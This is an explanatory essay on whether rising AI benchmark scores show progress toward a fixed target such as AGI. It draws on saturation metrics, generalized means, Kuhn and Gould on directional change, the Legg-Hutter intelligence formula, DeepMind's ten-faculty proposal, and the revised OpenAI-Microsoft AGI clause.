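# Whether successive AI models are progressing toward a fixed target, and what that means for forecasts

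## Two ways to read a rising line of scores

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies release new models every few months, and researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time of its release. A capability trend is a line fitted to the scores of successive models, plotted against their release dates. Most of these lines have gone up for years. Forecasters use them to estimate when AI might reach some endpoint, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined state in which AI has broad, roughly human-level ability.

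A rising line of scores could mean that the models are approaching a destination, in which case the line shows how fast. It could also mean only that the models keep changing in the same direction on whatever researchers have chosen to measure, in which case the line doesn't show where the change leads, or whether it leads to an endpoint at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organization RAND, separates two disagreements among experts about AGI, one over whether the current trajectory will continue and the other over whether it is "pointed at the right destination." A forecaster can therefore correctly predict that scores will keep rising but misjudge what the rise means.

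### What goes into a trend

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on the same 615 business analysis questions. The models were released over roughly two years. With partial credit, the mean score rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 80.7% for GPT-4.1, 84.9% for GPT-5 and 87.2% for GPT-5.4. When only complete answers earned credit, scores were lower but rose more, from 13.2% for the oldest model to 47.6% for the newest.

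No score can pass 100%, so a line on a single benchmark must eventually flatten. A benchmark is saturated when models score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone would produce. If the result is R, their saturation index is exp(−R²). Five identical scores give an index of 1, a gap of one standard error gives about 0.37, and a gap of two gives about 0.02. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined showed saturation. The best models' scores can also cluster well below the maximum, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. A new kind of model may then spread the scores out again.

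Saturation makes it hard to plot long trends. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says a benchmark usually lasts one to three years. To address this, it built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. When the same models have taken two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder, and a model gets a higher index value by doing well on the harder ones. The drawback is that the index, unlike a single benchmark, has no top score. Epoch AI describes an index value on its own as an abstract number, and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

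Extrapolation means extending a fitted line past the dates that supplied its points. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted a line to the models that led the field at release and extended it three years, to October 2028. This gave a forecast gain of 1.8 units on their scale, about double the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5. They called the forecast naive and warned that a change in whatever drives the trend could make it wrong. The forecast is only for a score and includes no claim that 1.8 more units would bring AI to any particular state.

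### Change, direction and progress

People use a line like this to support three claims, each stronger than the last. The weakest is that the scores changed. This is hardly in doubt for the business benchmark, where the 95% confidence interval is 62.0% to 65.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 85.8% to 88.7% for GPT-5.4. Inferring that the models changed takes more care. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a benchmark result as an observation that depends on the model, the version of the test, the instructions, the computing budget, the grader and the date. The same model's score may change if it gets more computation per question or a different grader.

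A stronger claim is that the scores kept changing in one direction. Whether a trend line supports this claim depends on which models it covers. The business benchmark follows a single company's releases, whose scores could have fallen. Many trend lines, including the ECI trend, cover only models that held the top score when they came out, and a series of records cannot fall. Such a line can still show how quickly new records are set, but it rises because of how the models were selected.

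Direction also depends on what one measures. Biologists have long argued about this, because evolution looks like progress on some attributes and decline on others. For example, the human lineage has gone backward in its ability to synthesize its own components. CARTA's *Human Evolution and Progress*, a text from a research center on human origins, points out that bacteria can synthesize all of theirs, while humans depend on other organisms.

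The strongest claim is that the scores show progress. CARTA defines progress as directional change toward a better state, which combines a description (the change had a direction) with an evaluation (the later state is better). *Science and Progress*, an essay on the same debate, breaks the evaluation into two steps. Someone must pick the feature that orders the states and then decide which end of the order is better, because the sequence alone doesn't determine either.

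Forecasters need a slightly different notion of progress, because they can't derive a date from the judgment that models are getting better. They need progress toward a target, which is change that reduces the distance to a target specified independently of that change. This notion involves no value judgment, so models could make progress toward a state that nobody wants. They could also become far more useful every year without getting closer to a given target, and a person who says "AI has made enormous progress" may mean only that models have become more useful.

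### What it takes to show progress toward a target

A claim that models are approaching a target needs a target fixed in advance. If forecasters choose or adjust the target after seeing the scores, they can place it wherever the line is heading, and any steady change will look like progress toward it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, avoids this problem by taking its endpoint from theory. It places machine intelligence on a continuum that ends in what it calls Universal AI, a mathematical ideal, with human-level AGI as a stage along the way. This does not yet establish where today's models fall on the continuum.

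Forecasting when AI will reach a fixed target requires a measure of the distance left. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI wrote that systems able to solve very hard problems seem "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher" than 20%, while conceding that they still had serious weaknesses. The post gives no unit for these percentages. They could refer to a researcher's tasks, a researcher's working hours or the engineering effort needed to build an artificial researcher, and each would suggest a different date for reaching 100%.

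Besides a target and a measure, a claim of progress needs evidence that the distance to the target shrank. A later case from OpenAI comes closer to meeting all of these conditions. In the fall of 2025 OpenAI announced the goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and in *Research acceleration* (2026) it reported that it had reached the goal, according to its own measurements. By an intern it means a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI thus set the goal and deadline before it had the result, and it published data showing that its agents' success rates on researchers' tasks had generally increased between January and July. But the definition sets no required success rate and no limit on human help. In the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once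 in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The phrase "under human direction" permits that much help, though a stricter definition might not have.

Every ordinary benchmark has a built-in target, which is full marks. The target is fixed before the models take the test, subtracting a model's score from it gives the distance left, and repeated testing shows whether that distance has shrunk. This may be part of why a rising line looks so much like an approach to something. But the distance depends on the scoring rule. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* scores the same models on the same questions under two rules. Under the partial-credit rule, the four OpenAI models went from 36.1 points short of full marks to 12.8, closing almost two-thirds of the gap. Under the complete-answer rule, they went from 86.8 points short to 52.4, closing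 about two-fifths of it. Full marks on 615 business questions is also a different target from general intelligence, so someone would have to show that reaching the first brings a model closer to the second.

### Three invented models

The difference between a rising average and a shrinking distance is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose models A, B and C come out at the start of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and each is scored out of 100 on four abilities.

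| Ability | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 70 | 95 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 70 | 95 |
| Learning from experience | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Judgment | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The mean rises from 32.5 to 47.5 to 60, but all of the gain comes from coding and mathematics, which are now each only five points below a perfect score. A fourth model with perfect scores on both, and no improvement elsewhere, would have a mean of (100 + 100 + 20 + 30) / 4 = 62.5. The mean cannot pass that figure unless judgment or learning from experience improves.

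Suppose the target is a score of at least 90 on every ability. One way to measure a model's distance from it is to add up the points by which the model falls short. The total is 230 for A, 170 for B and 130 for C, so C has closed 43% of A's gap. Another way is to count the abilities that reach 90, which gives none for A, none for B and two out of four for C. A third is to look at the weakest score, since the target requires every ability to reach 90. That score is 20 for all three models, so by this measure the distance is 70 points in 2026, the same as in 2024.

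Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, gives a family of averages that connects these cases. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalized mean is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

where the exponent p controls how far strong abilities may make up for weak ones. At p = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and a surplus in coding fully offsets a deficit in judgment. As p falls, weak scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean (taken as a limit), at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p heads toward minus infinity it becomes the minimum. The last column of the table below gives the highest value a later model could reach if learning and judgment stayed where they are.

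| Average | Model A | Model B | Model C | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean (p = 1) | 32.5 | 47.5 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 31.3 | 41.4 | 48.2 | 49.5 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 30.0 | 35.7 | 38.3 | 38.7 |
| Minimum | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A model that met the target would score at least 90 in every row, so any average of its scores would also be at least 90. For models that haven't met the target, the choice of average greatly affects how close they appear to be.

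The minimum can miss important progress, so it isn't necessarily a more accurate measure than the mean. If a fourth model raised judgment from 30 to 95, the minimum would still be 20, although most people would say that something important had happened. Fourati rejects the pure minimum as a practical score because it changes only when the weakest ability does, and prefers to average the results over exponents from −1 to 1. Applied to published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten cognitive abilities, the ordinary mean rises from 27% to 58%, the harmonic mean is zero for both models, and the blended score rises from 7% to 24%. Which of these best describes the distance to general intelligence depends on how much one ability can substitute for another in the work one cares about.

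### From a line to a date

Forecasters estimate when a target will be reached by dividing the remaining distance by the rate of progress. A trend gives the rate, but the distance has to come from another source. If the target is vague or the measure of distance is wrong, the date will be wrong too, however well the line fits. Costa makes a similar point when he lists what a dated forecast adds to a set of scores: a defined target quantity, a variable against which to track progress (such as time or computing power), and a rule for when the threshold counts as crossed.

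The invented models show how large the error can be. A straight line through their three means rises 13.75 points a year and passes within one point of each. Extended, it reaches 90 in early 2028. But it also predicts 74 at the start of 2027, well above 62.5, the highest mean that gains in coding and mathematics alone can produce. If learning from experience and judgment stay flat, the forecast will fail within a year, and the mean will still be far below the target in 2028. The 2028 date could be about right if both start to climb steeply with the next release, but the three means used to fit the line are the same in either case.

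## Arguments that change can have a direction without a destination

Long before anyone plotted the scores of AI models, psychologists studying child development, historians studying scientific theories and biologists studying animal species were asking whether a steady change must have an endpoint. Several concluded that a process can keep moving in one direction without moving toward anything.

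### What development adds to change

Kallio and Marchand (2012), in *An overview of the concepts of change and development*, give a minimal definition of change: something persists from one time to another, and one of its properties differs between the two. In a chapter of the collection *The concept of development* (1957), the philosopher Ernest Nagel set two further conditions for development, neither of which includes a final state. A system must start out with a definite structure and definite capacities, and a sequence of changes must leave lasting, novel additions to its structure and to the way it operates. A child who learns to talk meets both conditions, but a rusting nail doesn't, because rust gives it no new way of operating.

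Other writers think development does require a destination. Kallio and Marchand cite the psychologist Lourenço, who objected that Albert Bandura's theory of learning gives development no orientation and so confuses it with mere change. *A Formal Approach to the Concept of Development* describes a system that must pass from an initial state to a final one under transition rules. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* sets out the opposite view, held by the biological theorists Bich and Skillings, that an organism maintains itself at every stage of its development and no stage is merely a step on the way to the adult. Lerner, Hershberg and colleagues note in *Concepts and Theories of Human Development* that the meaning of "development" is still in dispute. More data won't settle it, since two psychologists can agree on every measurement of a child and still disagree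 about whether the child has developed.

Psychologists can study adults to see where a child's development ends. But in *Imagery and Cognitive Development*, Kosslyn complains that most of them describe the adult mind from intuition and then work backward to explain the child's development, so a mistake about the adult mind distorts their account of the whole process. AI forecasters have no finished system to study, and no single thing that persists and grows. GPT-4 Turbo didn't turn into GPT-5, because OpenAI trained a new model. A series of releases is therefore more like a succession of theories or a line of descent than a growing child.

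### Advance from a starting point

Thomas Kuhn ended *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by arguing that science can have a direction without a destination. A scientific community works within a paradigm, a shared framework of theory and model solutions. When the paradigm fails on important problems, a rival may replace it, but scientists resist the rival unless it seems to solve a recognized problem that nothing else can and to keep a large part of the old paradigm's ability to solve problems. A community that keeps choosing this way will accumulate more solutions, and more precise ones. But with each change, some old problems drop out of the science and specialists find it harder to talk to outsiders.

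Scientists choosing a new framework compare it with the one they already have, not with a complete and true account of nature, so the number of solved problems can grow without science getting closer to such an account. Kuhn concluded that science evolves from primitive beginnings but not "toward anything." He took the comparison with Darwin seriously. Earlier evolutionists such as Lamarck and Spencer had thought that evolution carried out a plan. Darwin kept the steady emergence of more elaborate organisms but removed the plan, and many people found its removal harder to accept than descent from apes.

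In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn made the direction more precise. Given two theories from the same line of descent, neither too close to its origin, an impartial observer should be able to tell which is later from the accuracy of its predictions, the number of problems it solves and how specialized its subject matter is. If so, scientific development is "unidirectional and irreversible." But Kuhn saw no matching direction in the theories' accounts of what the world consists of. Newton's mechanics solves more puzzles than Aristotle's, and Einstein's solves more than Newton's, yet in some important respects general relativity and Aristotle's physics are closer to each other than either is to Newton's mechanics.

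The same observer could work out the release order of the four OpenAI models in the business benchmark from their scores alone. That would meet Kuhn's standard for a one-way process, but a forecaster couldn't use it to predict a date.

Kuhn's reason for doubting that science has a destination is harder to apply to AI. He thought that nobody can compare a theory with what is "really there" except by relying on some theory. He also held that rival paradigms are incommensurable, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Thomas Kuhn* explains as having no common measure for assessing them. But an employer who wants to know whether a model can do an accountant's job can watch accountants at work and compare. Kuhn's argument establishes that progress doesn't need a destination, but leaves open whether AI has one. This is a much bigger problem for forecasts of "general intelligence" than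 for forecasts of automated accounting.

### A random walk beside a wall

In *Full House* (1996), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould went further and argued that change may have a direction even when nothing pushes it that way. He imagined a drunkard who leaves a bar and staggers along the sidewalk between the bar's wall and the gutter. Each stagger is as likely to take him toward the wall as toward the gutter. He can't go through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter.

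*A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility as a Largest-Scale Trend* summarizes Gould's claim that the apparent trend toward greater complexity in evolution arose without any selection for complexity. On his account, complexity varies at random, but life began near the minimum, since an organism much simpler than a bacterium couldn't live, so complexity had more room to increase than to decrease.

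In an invented example, sixteen lineages start at complexity 0, the minimum. In each period, half of the lineages at each level move up by one and the other half move down by one, except at level 0, where the other half stay put.

| Period | At 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
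| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.19 | 4 |

The maximum rises in every period and the mean rises too, though more lineages end at 0 than at any other level. Above 0, moves up and moves down cancel out, so the entire gain in the mean comes from the lineages at 0, which can go up but not down. In the last period, three of the six lineages at 0 moved up, which raised the mean by 3/16, or about 0.19. In the next period, the single lineage at 4 is as likely to drop to 3 as to rise to 5, but someone who plotted only the maximum would see a straight line and predict 5.

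Many AI trend lines plot only record holders, so they too chart a maximum, but that doesn't mean AI companies are moving at random. If the random walk continued with the same 16 lineages, new records would become rarer, and the maximum would grow roughly as the square root of time. A record line that stays straight for years is therefore some evidence of a push in one direction, provided the scale's units mean the same thing throughout. In biology, too, not every proposed large-scale trend fits Gould's account. *A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility as a Largest-Scale Trend* agrees that average complexity had to rise from its starting point, but proposes that selection favors evolutionary versatility, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which a lineage can vary.

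### Telling a push from a spread

*Evolutionary Trends* (Gregory, 2008) explains the biologist Daniel McShea's distinction between driven and passive trends, which helps clarify this disagreement. In a driven trend, most lineages tend to change in the same direction. In a passive trend, lineages change in different directions but the average still shifts, often because a limit on one side stops them from going further that way. "Passive" doesn't mean random or uncaused, and a trend can be driven within each small group but passive across all of them.

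McShea supposes, as an example, that primates have become more intelligent on average. If the trend is driven, it is reasonable to expect further gains. If it is passive, there is upward pressure only near the bottom of the range, and a species at the top, such as humans, is as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it. The distinction matters to forecasters because frontier models are by definition at the top of their range.

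Gregory describes several tests. They concern organisms, so their application to AI here is only an illustration.

The simplest test is to see whether the minimum rises along with the average and the maximum. If it does, the trend is probably driven. For AI, one could take every model released in each half-year, including small ones, and check whether the weakest are improving. The result would depend heavily on which models are included. Companies withdraw old models, so the weakest model on sale could get better even if no company's successor ever beat its predecessor. Gregory describes the equivalent for fossils, in which simple groups happen to die out and more complex ones happen to replace them. The opposite error is also possible, because developers still build tiny models for phones, and these could keep the minimum low even if the trend were strongly driven.

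The subclade test examines a group of related species that lives well away from the wall. The group's values should spread about evenly in both directions if the trend is passive, but have a longer tail on the high side if it is driven. A researcher could try this on the variants that different teams have made from one mid-range open model, though teams tend not to publish variants that came out worse, and that alone would distort the distribution.

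Gregory considers comparing ancestors with their descendants the most powerful test of whether a trend is passive or driven. The ancestor should start from the middle of the range, because descendants of a species at the lower limit can't go any lower. Roughly equal numbers of rises and falls point to a passive trend, and a large majority of rises points to a driven one. The four OpenAI models on the business benchmark form three such pairs, and the later model scored higher in all three. If rises and falls were equally likely, that would happen one time in eight. A proper test would need models from many companies and a separate comparison for each ability, since coding could show a driven trend while judgment showed none.

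Textbooks long presented horses as growing steadily larger. According to Gregory, their body size barely changed for the first 35 million years of the group's 55-million-year history. Later the average rose mainly because the largest horses got larger as the group diversified, while some lineages shrank. If the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had survived instead of the modern genus, the trend would not have been so apparent. Anyone who traces the history of AI backward from today's leading models also risks mistaking the path to the survivors for a general trend, so that history would need to include the companies that fell behind.

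AI would probably still pass most of these tests, since companies rarely replace their best model with a worse one. Passing would justify expecting further increases, but it wouldn't reveal an endpoint. Similarly, selection can favor larger bodies in every generation without the species heading toward any particular size.

### The first step

Critics of AI made a version of this argument in the 1960s. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, thought his colleagues underestimated how much remained to be done after an early success. He argued that getting a computer to do something a little is a much smaller step than getting from there to doing it well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also worried that the method itself might never reach the goal. A man climbing a tree can correctly report that he is getting closer to the moon, but he can't reach it by climbing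 higher.

These distinct objections have fared differently. Bar-Hillel's best-known example, from 1960, was the sentence "The box was in the pen," in a story about a child looking for his toy box. A translator has to know the sizes of things to realize that the pen is a playpen, and Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a machine enough knowledge of that kind. Current language models handle the sentence easily, so the large second step was possible, though it took more than half a century. The gap he described still shows up in newer tasks. On the business benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo did fairly well with partial credit but seldom gave a complete answer, though its successors have since closed much of that gap.

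Dreyfus's argument is stronger for the programs he was criticizing. Engineers built the early translation systems from dictionaries and grammatical rules, but the systems that could eventually tell a playpen from a writing pen learned from enormous quantities of text. Someone who extended the 1960 trend in rule-based translation might have predicted the eventual result correctly while being wrong about nearly everything that produced it.

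In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell restated the argument as the first of four fallacies, the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She pointed out that people had greeted the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps toward something much broader. Deep Blue was not such a step, since its method of searching through chess moves led to little outside games, and IBM's attempt to make Watson into a medical adviser largely failed. But GPT-3 did lead to broader systems. Its successors are still large networks trained to predict text, with further training added, and they now write software and, with human help, complete research tasks that would take a skilled person days.

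The argument still holds as a warning about inference, because GPT-3's success in 2021 was not enough to show whether it was a step toward general intelligence or a first step that would lead nowhere. But the argument has done badly as a reason to expect language models to stall early. They have improved far more than the comparison to climbing a tree suggested, and they can do a wider range of things. Whether the same approach can reach general intelligence depends partly on what general intelligence is, and a critic can accept every success so far and still doubt that it will. That doubt now needs a specific reason, such as an ability the method can't supply, rather than the general point that first steps sometimes lead nowhere.

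### Steering toward a stated goal

All of the biological arguments are weaker when applied to AI because AI companies, unlike natural selection, have intentions. They announce what they want to build, hire people to build it, measure the results and discard the versions that fall short. Gregory notes that a driven trend in biology can arise from a constraint on how bodies grow, without selection for the trait. In AI, companies openly drive the trend. OpenAI, for example, announced its research-intern goal about a year before reporting that it had met it.

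Steering also lets people correct a proxy that has drifted away from the goal. If models do well on a test and then fail at the work it was supposed to represent, researchers can write a better test, and customers can switch to another product. Even Kuhn gives this reply some support. He attributed the fast pace of science partly to scientists' freedom to choose problems they expect to solve, and contrasted them with engineers, who often have to take on whatever urgently needs solving. If AI development is engineering, his picture of advance without a goal may not describe it.

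AI developers do some of both. They want systems that can do a whole job, but they progress fastest where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics. A stated goal doesn't guarantee that developers will put their effort into the part they are furthest from achieving.

Leaders of AI companies sometimes present AGI as the next stage of history rather than something they have chosen. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, finds this in a close reading of two essays from autumn 2024, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman goes from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to a "path to the Intelligence Age," and Barkett observes that a path implies a destination that was there before anyone set out. Amodei's essay is less direct evidence. He writes of "where humanity was already headed," but he means democracy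 and the rule of law, which AI could help humanity reach sooner, and he adds that the tendency may be only statistical. Two essays can't establish how the whole industry talks, and Barkett makes no claim about whether they persuaded readers.

The study separates two easily confused reasons for expecting AGI. The first is that developers are working toward it. This reason holds only while people keep choosing and funding AGI, which a forecaster can check. The second is that history is heading toward AGI almost regardless of those choices. This resembles theories of evolution before Darwin, in which the later stages were already contained in the plan, and it gives a forecaster nothing to check.

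Companies that select for benchmark scores can also be selecting for their real goal, though less strongly. Suppose a company trains 100 candidate models and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the relationship between score and goal is linear, the winner's expected lead on the goal is 2.5 × r standard deviations, where r is the correlation between the two among those candidates. The lead is 2.0 if r is 0.8, 0.75 if r is 0.3, and zero if r is zero. How much selecting for scores also selects for the goal is therefore an empirical matter.

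A chart of models from different years is a poor basis for estimating r, the correlation between test scores and real usefulness. Newer models usually have more computing power and better data behind them, which can raise both scores and usefulness and make the correlation look strong. Among 100 candidates from the same company in the same month, differences in score may come largely from how closely each one's training material happened to resemble the test, so r could be lower.

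The value researchers expect for r depends on what they think intelligence is. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) describe two camps that interpret the same results differently. Realists think intelligence is one universal capacity, so they see larger models' improvement on many different tasks as convergence on that capacity. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each suited to its setting, and see models that have adapted to particular benchmarks. One of the pluralists' examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has traveled. This works very well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest. Selection made the ant good at getting home in the desert, and pluralists think it would be a mistake to rank that ability on a universal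 scale of navigation.

A company can test which camp is closer to the truth when the target is narrow. For example, it can pick models by their scores on accounting questions, give them real accounts to prepare, and count how many of those accounts an accountant has to correct. To run a similar test for general intelligence, the company would first have to decide what to count.

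## Whether general intelligence is a fixed target

Measuring general intelligence requires choosing which tasks to count and how much weight to give each. If there is a correct choice, models have a fixed target to approach. If the choice is arbitrary, two forecasters can agree about what every existing model can do and still expect AGI in different decades because they chose different tasks or weights.

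### A formula for intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the most exact definition in 2007. They boiled some 70 informal definitions down to one idea, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent, π, can be a person, a program or anything else that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment, μ, might be a maze, a game or a simulated office. It returns a new observation and a reward after each action. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment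 whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand, and every extra bit halves the weight. Υ, the weighted sum of the agent's expected rewards across E, is its intelligence.

The formula doesn't refer to humans or to this year's best model, so nobody can adjust the target after seeing the scores. The scale also has a maximum, reached by AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter described. Universal AI, which Genewein and colleagues (including Legg and Hutter) treat as the endpoint of machine intelligence, comes from this line of theory.

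But nobody can compute Υ. Doing so requires K(μ), the length of the shortest program that simulates μ. Some shorter candidates will run forever without producing anything, and no general method can tell these apart from the ones that are just slow. A search can therefore find a short program without proving that it is the shortest. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, so a researcher could only estimate Υ from a sample.

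A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore fix a reference machine, a universal computer whose programs they measure in bits. Suppose there are only two environments, a chess game and a maze. On machine 1, the chess game takes 2 bits and the maze takes 4, which gives them weights of 1/4 and 1/16. On machine 2, the lengths are swapped, and so are the weights.

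| Agent | Reward in chess | Reward in maze | Υ on machine 1 | Υ on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.238 | 0.106 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.219 |

Agent A is more intelligent on machine 1 and agent B on machine 2, though neither agent has changed. The difference between two machines is limited. A translator program lets one run the other's programs, so the lengths of the shortest programs on the two machines never differ by more than the translator's length. But a translator of only 20 bits allows the weights to differ by a factor of about a million. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable agent, however poor, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost the maximum. The formula therefore defines a fixed quantity only once someone has picked the machine, and the theory gives no way to pick it. Even with a machine chosen, the formula doesn't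 specify what score would count as AGI.

### Ten faculties and a human yardstick

Legg also coauthored a more practical proposal from Google DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition combine several of the others. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

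In their protocol, testers first give the system many tasks that test each faculty. An outside party audits the tasks, which stay private so that developers can't train on them. Next, a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten results as a profile. Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed a comparable score in 2025 that used a well-educated adult as the standard.

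This proposal is much closer to something a forecaster could use. Researchers can fix the tasks and the sample in advance, and because they keep the faculties separate, they don't have to decide how to weigh memory against reasoning. They do have to combine different tasks within each faculty, and Burnell and colleagues don't specify how to do that or at what percentile AGI begins. They describe one system that beats the human median on all ten faculties and another that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten.

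Most people would fail even the lower of these standards for "human-level" ability, which requires beating the sample's median on all ten faculties. Half of the sample beats the median on any one faculty. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would beat it on all ten. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the real share would be larger, but it could reach half only if the same people were in the top half on every faculty.

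Many of the tests also didn't exist when the framework came out. The accompanying announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Forecasters therefore had no adequate series of past scores to extrapolate for these five faculties, which are half of those in the framework.

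### Economic output and a contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition is appealing because it refers to work done outside the laboratory. But when a machine makes a task cheap, the task's share of economic value shrinks and people move on to other work, so the list of valuable tasks keeps changing. Fixing the list at one date creates another problem, because machines can come to outperform people at most of the tasks on it without anyone considering them close to AGI. In 1800 most Americans worked in farming, and machines such as combine harvesters now outperform people at most of what those farmers did.

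OpenAI also needed a definition of AGI for its contract with Microsoft, because Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. A later agreement, according to documents The Information reported on in 2024, counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is measurable, but a company could pass that test with a narrow product that sold well.

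In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In late February 2026, a joint statement on Microsoft's blog confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026), in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, and Microsoft (2026) announced that they had amended the deal again.

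| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity for Microsoft | Until AGI | None; OpenAI may use any cloud provider |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

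OpenAI's April statement doesn't mention AGI. Its nearest equivalent is the promise that payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Willison inferred from this phrase that the AGI clause had been dropped, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed this in September, when the company launched its model GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) relays a report of the briefing, where Brockman said the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached, called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept," and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

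Two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried a profit threshold and a panel of experts before settling on calendar dates. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that AGI is hard to specify well enough for a contract. The companies also had commercial reasons to change the deal, since OpenAI could now sell through other cloud providers and both companies gained predictability.

### The case against a single scale

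Some philosophers think these difficulties were inevitable. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) builds on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who rejects the familiar picture of AI progressing from narrow systems to human-level AGI and then to superintelligence. Schneider calls chatbots "savant systems" because they far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that almost any adult can do. They would have to get worse at many things to become indistinguishable from a normal human, so AI may never pass through a humanlike stage as it improves.

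Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and more general intelligence as success across a broader range of both. Measuring this on a single scale would require sorting all possible tasks into types, weighting the types, scoring a system on each and combining the results. One way of doing this might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible way would give a very different number. Basing the weights on human life doesn't solve the problem, because it favors what humans happen to be good at. They point out that apes, for example, presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling.

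The argument is much weaker if abilities rise and fall together, because most reasonable weightings would then give similar rankings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the correlations are weak across species and note that an IQ score, even if it reflects broader ability in humans, needn't reflect it in a machine. For AI models, this is a statistical question about whether there is a general factor, a single dimension behind many different scores.

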